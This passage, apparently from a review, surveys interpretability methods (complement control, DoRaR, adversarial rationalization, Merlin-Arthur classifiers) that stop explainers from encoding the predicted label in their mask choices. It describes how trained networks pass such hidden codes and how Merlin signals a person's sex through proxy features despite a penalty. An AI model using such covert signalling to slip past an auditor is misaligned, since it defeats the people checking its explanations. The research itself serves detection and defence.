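Complement control helps most in the explainer that receives the predicted label, where the code was strongest. On the longer reviews with marked passages, it raised the share of that explainer's words that fell inside the passages from 68% back to 86%, while accuracy fell by only about one point. When people tried to judge reviews from the words this explainer had hidden, they said they had too little information in 54.0% of cases, compared with 43.5% for the 2016 method.

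An explanation is provably optimal for this training if the shown words are enough to predict the label, the hidden words aren't, and the selection is short. But some codes meet all three conditions, including the explainer that shows only the relevant bit in the three-bit example. Complement control can't detect that c is missing because the hidden bits alone reveal nothing about the label, which is also why ROAR gives this explainer a perfect score.

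Qin, Amariucai and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method*, combine a check on the hidden part with random replacements. They call the problem "encoding prediction in the explanation". Their method, DoRaR, explains a fixed classifier f. One generative network tries to rebuild the whole picture from the shown part, and another tries to rebuild it from the hidden part, with values from the training data filling the gaps in both cases. The classifier f then classifies both rebuilt pictures, and the explainer minimises

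(1 − α)·(loss for the shown part) − α·(loss for the hidden part).

Each loss combines f's classification error with the difference between the rebuilt picture and the original. Because f receives complete pictures, it doesn't have to classify pictures with holes. But the generative networks train together with the explainer, so they could learn to read answers encoded in the masks. The first generative network could learn to draw a 7 whenever it detects the mask that stands for "7". The random filling makes the mask harder to detect, though Qin and colleagues acknowledge that it can't remove every trace.

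The DoRaR paper tests its method on data with a known answer. The researchers recorded 18 people repeating a set pattern of mouse movements and, in half of the recordings, replaced 16 points of the last movement with straight segments. A classifier recognised the altered recordings with 99.78% accuracy, so a correct explanation should mark those 16 points. VIBI, an earlier joint method, reached 97% accuracy with its own predictor, although none of the features it selected were in the altered stretch. DoRaR marked the stretch more often than every competitor except SmoothGrad, a much slower gradient-based method that did about as well.

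Qin and colleagues criticise REAL-X for leaving too much evidence outside its masks. When it could show 24 of the 49 blocks in a digit image, the hidden blocks still gave 72.8% accuracy. REAL-X's objective doesn't include the hidden part, so it doesn't reward marking further evidence once the shown part is sufficient. Whether that is a fault depends on whether the mask should mark a region sufficient for the prediction or one whose removal destroys it. They also object that REAL-X explains its own predictor and not any given classifier. Training the predictor on f's outputs would partly answer this objection.

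### Forging the code

An explainer can use a comma as a code for "positive" only if commas aren't also selected from negative reviews. Chang and colleagues add a second explainer to stop such codes from working. For the class "positive", one explainer selects words from positive reviews and the other selects words from negative reviews. Both are trained to make a third network, the discriminator, classify their selection as coming from a positive review. If the first explainer selects commas, the second can select them too, and the discriminator learns to ignore them. The class "negative" has the same setup with the two kinds of review swapped.

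The rival's best strategy is to copy the first explainer's choices as far as its own texts allow. The share of its selections that contain a given word is then

min(share of the first explainer's selections with the word, share of negative reviews with the word).

Suppose 95% of reviews in each class contain a comma, while "delicious" appears in 30% of positive reviews and 5% of negative ones. The rival can select commas as often as the first explainer does, so a comma does not help the discriminator tell the classes apart. But the rival can select "delicious" in only 5% of its texts. If the two classes are equally common and both explainers select the word whenever it occurs, a selection containing "delicious" has an 86% chance of coming from a positive review (0.30/0.35). The first explainer therefore does best by selecting words that are much more common in its own class.

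Chang and colleagues prove this for texts in which words occur independently once the class is known, and for explainers that select each word independently. Real sentences satisfy neither assumption. On beer and hotel reviews, the method matched human annotations better than competing methods for five of six aspects. It failed on beer aroma, where 50.3% of the words it selected were inside the passages annotators had marked, compared with 70.5% for the 2016 method. Chang and colleagues suggest this is because the marked passages on aroma often mix praise and criticism, while their explainer selects evidence for one class at a time.

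*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu et al., 2025) traces codes of this kind to a sampling bias, through which the explainer can create a spurious correlation even if the dataset contains none. For example, full stops may be unrelated to the label in the original reviews, but if the explainer happens to select them more often from positive reviews, they become correlated with the label in the data that reaches the predictor.

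To illustrate this, they trained an explainer only to select about 10% of each text, with no reward for accuracy. A predictor trained on these selections was about 95% accurate on the training reviews. A predictor trained on full texts was only about 58% accurate on the same selections, so the selections contained little real sentiment. However, the first predictor did much worse on new reviews, so some of its 95% accuracy may come from memorising the training texts, which can happen without any bias in the selection.

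Their remedy also uses an attacker, which selects words from each review to make the predictor choose a wrong class. The predictor is trained to assign equal probabilities to all classes when given these selections. If it has learned to treat a full stop as a sign of a positive review, the attacker can select one from a negative review, and the predictor gradually unlearns the link. The attacker may also select real evidence, such as a kind remark in a negative review, which could teach the predictor to ignore such evidence, although ordinary training on positive reviews counteracts this. Liu and colleagues report better results than recent competing methods on six text datasets and two graph datasets.

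Other work on text limits the codes that can pass between the explainer and the predictor. Liu and colleagues report that FR, which has both networks use the same encoder, achieved the largest improvements among earlier remedies of this type. Another approach adds noise to the selected words, which might disrupt a code that depends on a single comma. Liu and colleagues warn that the earlier remedies sometimes still fail.

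### A classifier that may say "don't know"

Unlike the methods above, *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) provides a guarantee for a trained system based on error rates that can be measured on test data. It uses three networks, named after a protocol in complexity theory. Merlin selects features that should help the classifier, Arthur, find the right class. Morgana selects features that should make Arthur choose the wrong one. Arthur isn't told which of them selected a feature, and may answer "don't know".

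Suppose the task is to tell boats from islands, and every picture contains sea and sky. Merlin could show the sea for boats and the sky for islands. Morgana can then show the sky from a picture of a boat, which makes Arthur answer "island". Arthur's loss is lower if it answers "don't know" to both sea and sky, so Merlin's code stops working and Merlin has to show the boat itself.

The guarantee concerns precision. If Merlin shows a feature for a boat, the precision of that feature is the share of boats among all pictures that contain it. Let ε_c be the share of inputs for which Arthur fails to give the right class from Merlin's feature, and ε_s the share for which Morgana gets Arthur to give the wrong class, each taken for the worse of the two classes. Then

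average precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κ·ε_s/α) / (1 − ε_c + κ·ε_s/(α·B)).

B is the ratio of the larger class to the smaller one. α compares Morgana's success with Merlin's on inputs where Morgana could use one of Merlin's features, and equals 1 if they are equally successful. κ is the "asymmetric feature correlation", which is high when a group of features is spread thinly over many inputs of one class but concentrated in a few inputs of the other.

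Take error rates of 5%, equally large classes and an α of 1. If κ is 1, the guaranteed precision is

1 − 0.05 − 0.05/(0.95 + 0.05) = 0.90.

If κ is 6, it is

1 − 0.05 − 0.30/(0.95 + 0.30) = 0.71.

A feature that fully determines one of two equally common classes carries 1 bit of information. A precision of 0.90 guarantees at least 0.53 bits on average, while a precision of 0.71 guarantees only 0.13 bits. Once κ exceeds about 15, the guaranteed precision drops below 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

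Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate κ with fish and fruit. One class has six pictures with a single, different fruit in each, and one picture with six fish. The other class has six pictures with a single fish in each, and one picture with all six fruits. Each fruit appears in exactly one picture of each class, so seeing a particular fruit gives no information about the class. Yet Merlin can show a fruit for the first class and a fish for the second, and Arthur will be right for six pictures out of seven. Morgana can exploit this only in the two pictures with six objects. The errors therefore look small even though the features are uninformative, and a κ of 6 corrects for this. Complement control also fails on these pictures, because hiding the only fruit in a picture leaves the second predictor with nothing to use.

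Merlin-Arthur training handles the deciding bit c better than complement control does. Suppose the label equals a when c is 1 and b when c is 0. If Arthur accepts the relevant bit alone as proof, Morgana can show the other bit instead, which points to the wrong label on half of the inputs. Only the relevant bit together with c is safe. If the explainer can show only one bit, encoding c in the choice of bit raises ε_s to 50%, whereas REAL-X under the same limit uses this encoding with no sign of a problem in its accuracy.

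Wäldchen and colleagues also tried to make Merlin hide information. They used census records with 12 features and trained Arthur to accept only men, while Merlin could show one feature and was penalised for showing sex. When Morgana had no influence on training, Merlin hid the person's sex but signalled it by showing education for men and working hours for women. When training also required Arthur to resist Morgana at least 90% of the time, Merlin showed sex again despite the penalty. With a much larger penalty, Merlin stopped showing sex, but accuracy fell to 45%, so the discrimination stopped.

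They had removed marital status and family relationship from the records because both are strongly correlated with sex. With those features included, Merlin could use them to signal a person's sex. An adversary can prevent arbitrary codes, but it can't stop Merlin from using a feature that really predicts the label.

The guarantee also depends on κ and α, which are both hard to check. κ is difficult to compute for a large dataset. Its general upper bound is the number of features an input can contain, which grows exponentially with the number of pixels if any set of pixels counts as a feature. α depends on how good Morgana is. If Morgana succeeds half as often as Merlin, the guarantee in the first example falls from 0.90 to 0.85. An auditor who tests a company's classifier needs a Morgana about as powerful as the company's Merlin.

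The evidence so far comes from small problems. The theory covers two classes and assumes that each input has one definite label. Wäldchen and colleagues compared the bound with measured precision on two pairs of handwritten digits, 2 against 4 and 6 against 9. They measured precision by counting how many other pictures contained the same pixels, and calculated the bound by assuming that κ and α are both of the order of 1. The measured precision was always above the bound. The bound was close for large masks but much too low for very small ones, partly because Arthur then tended to stop classifying one of the two digits correctly.
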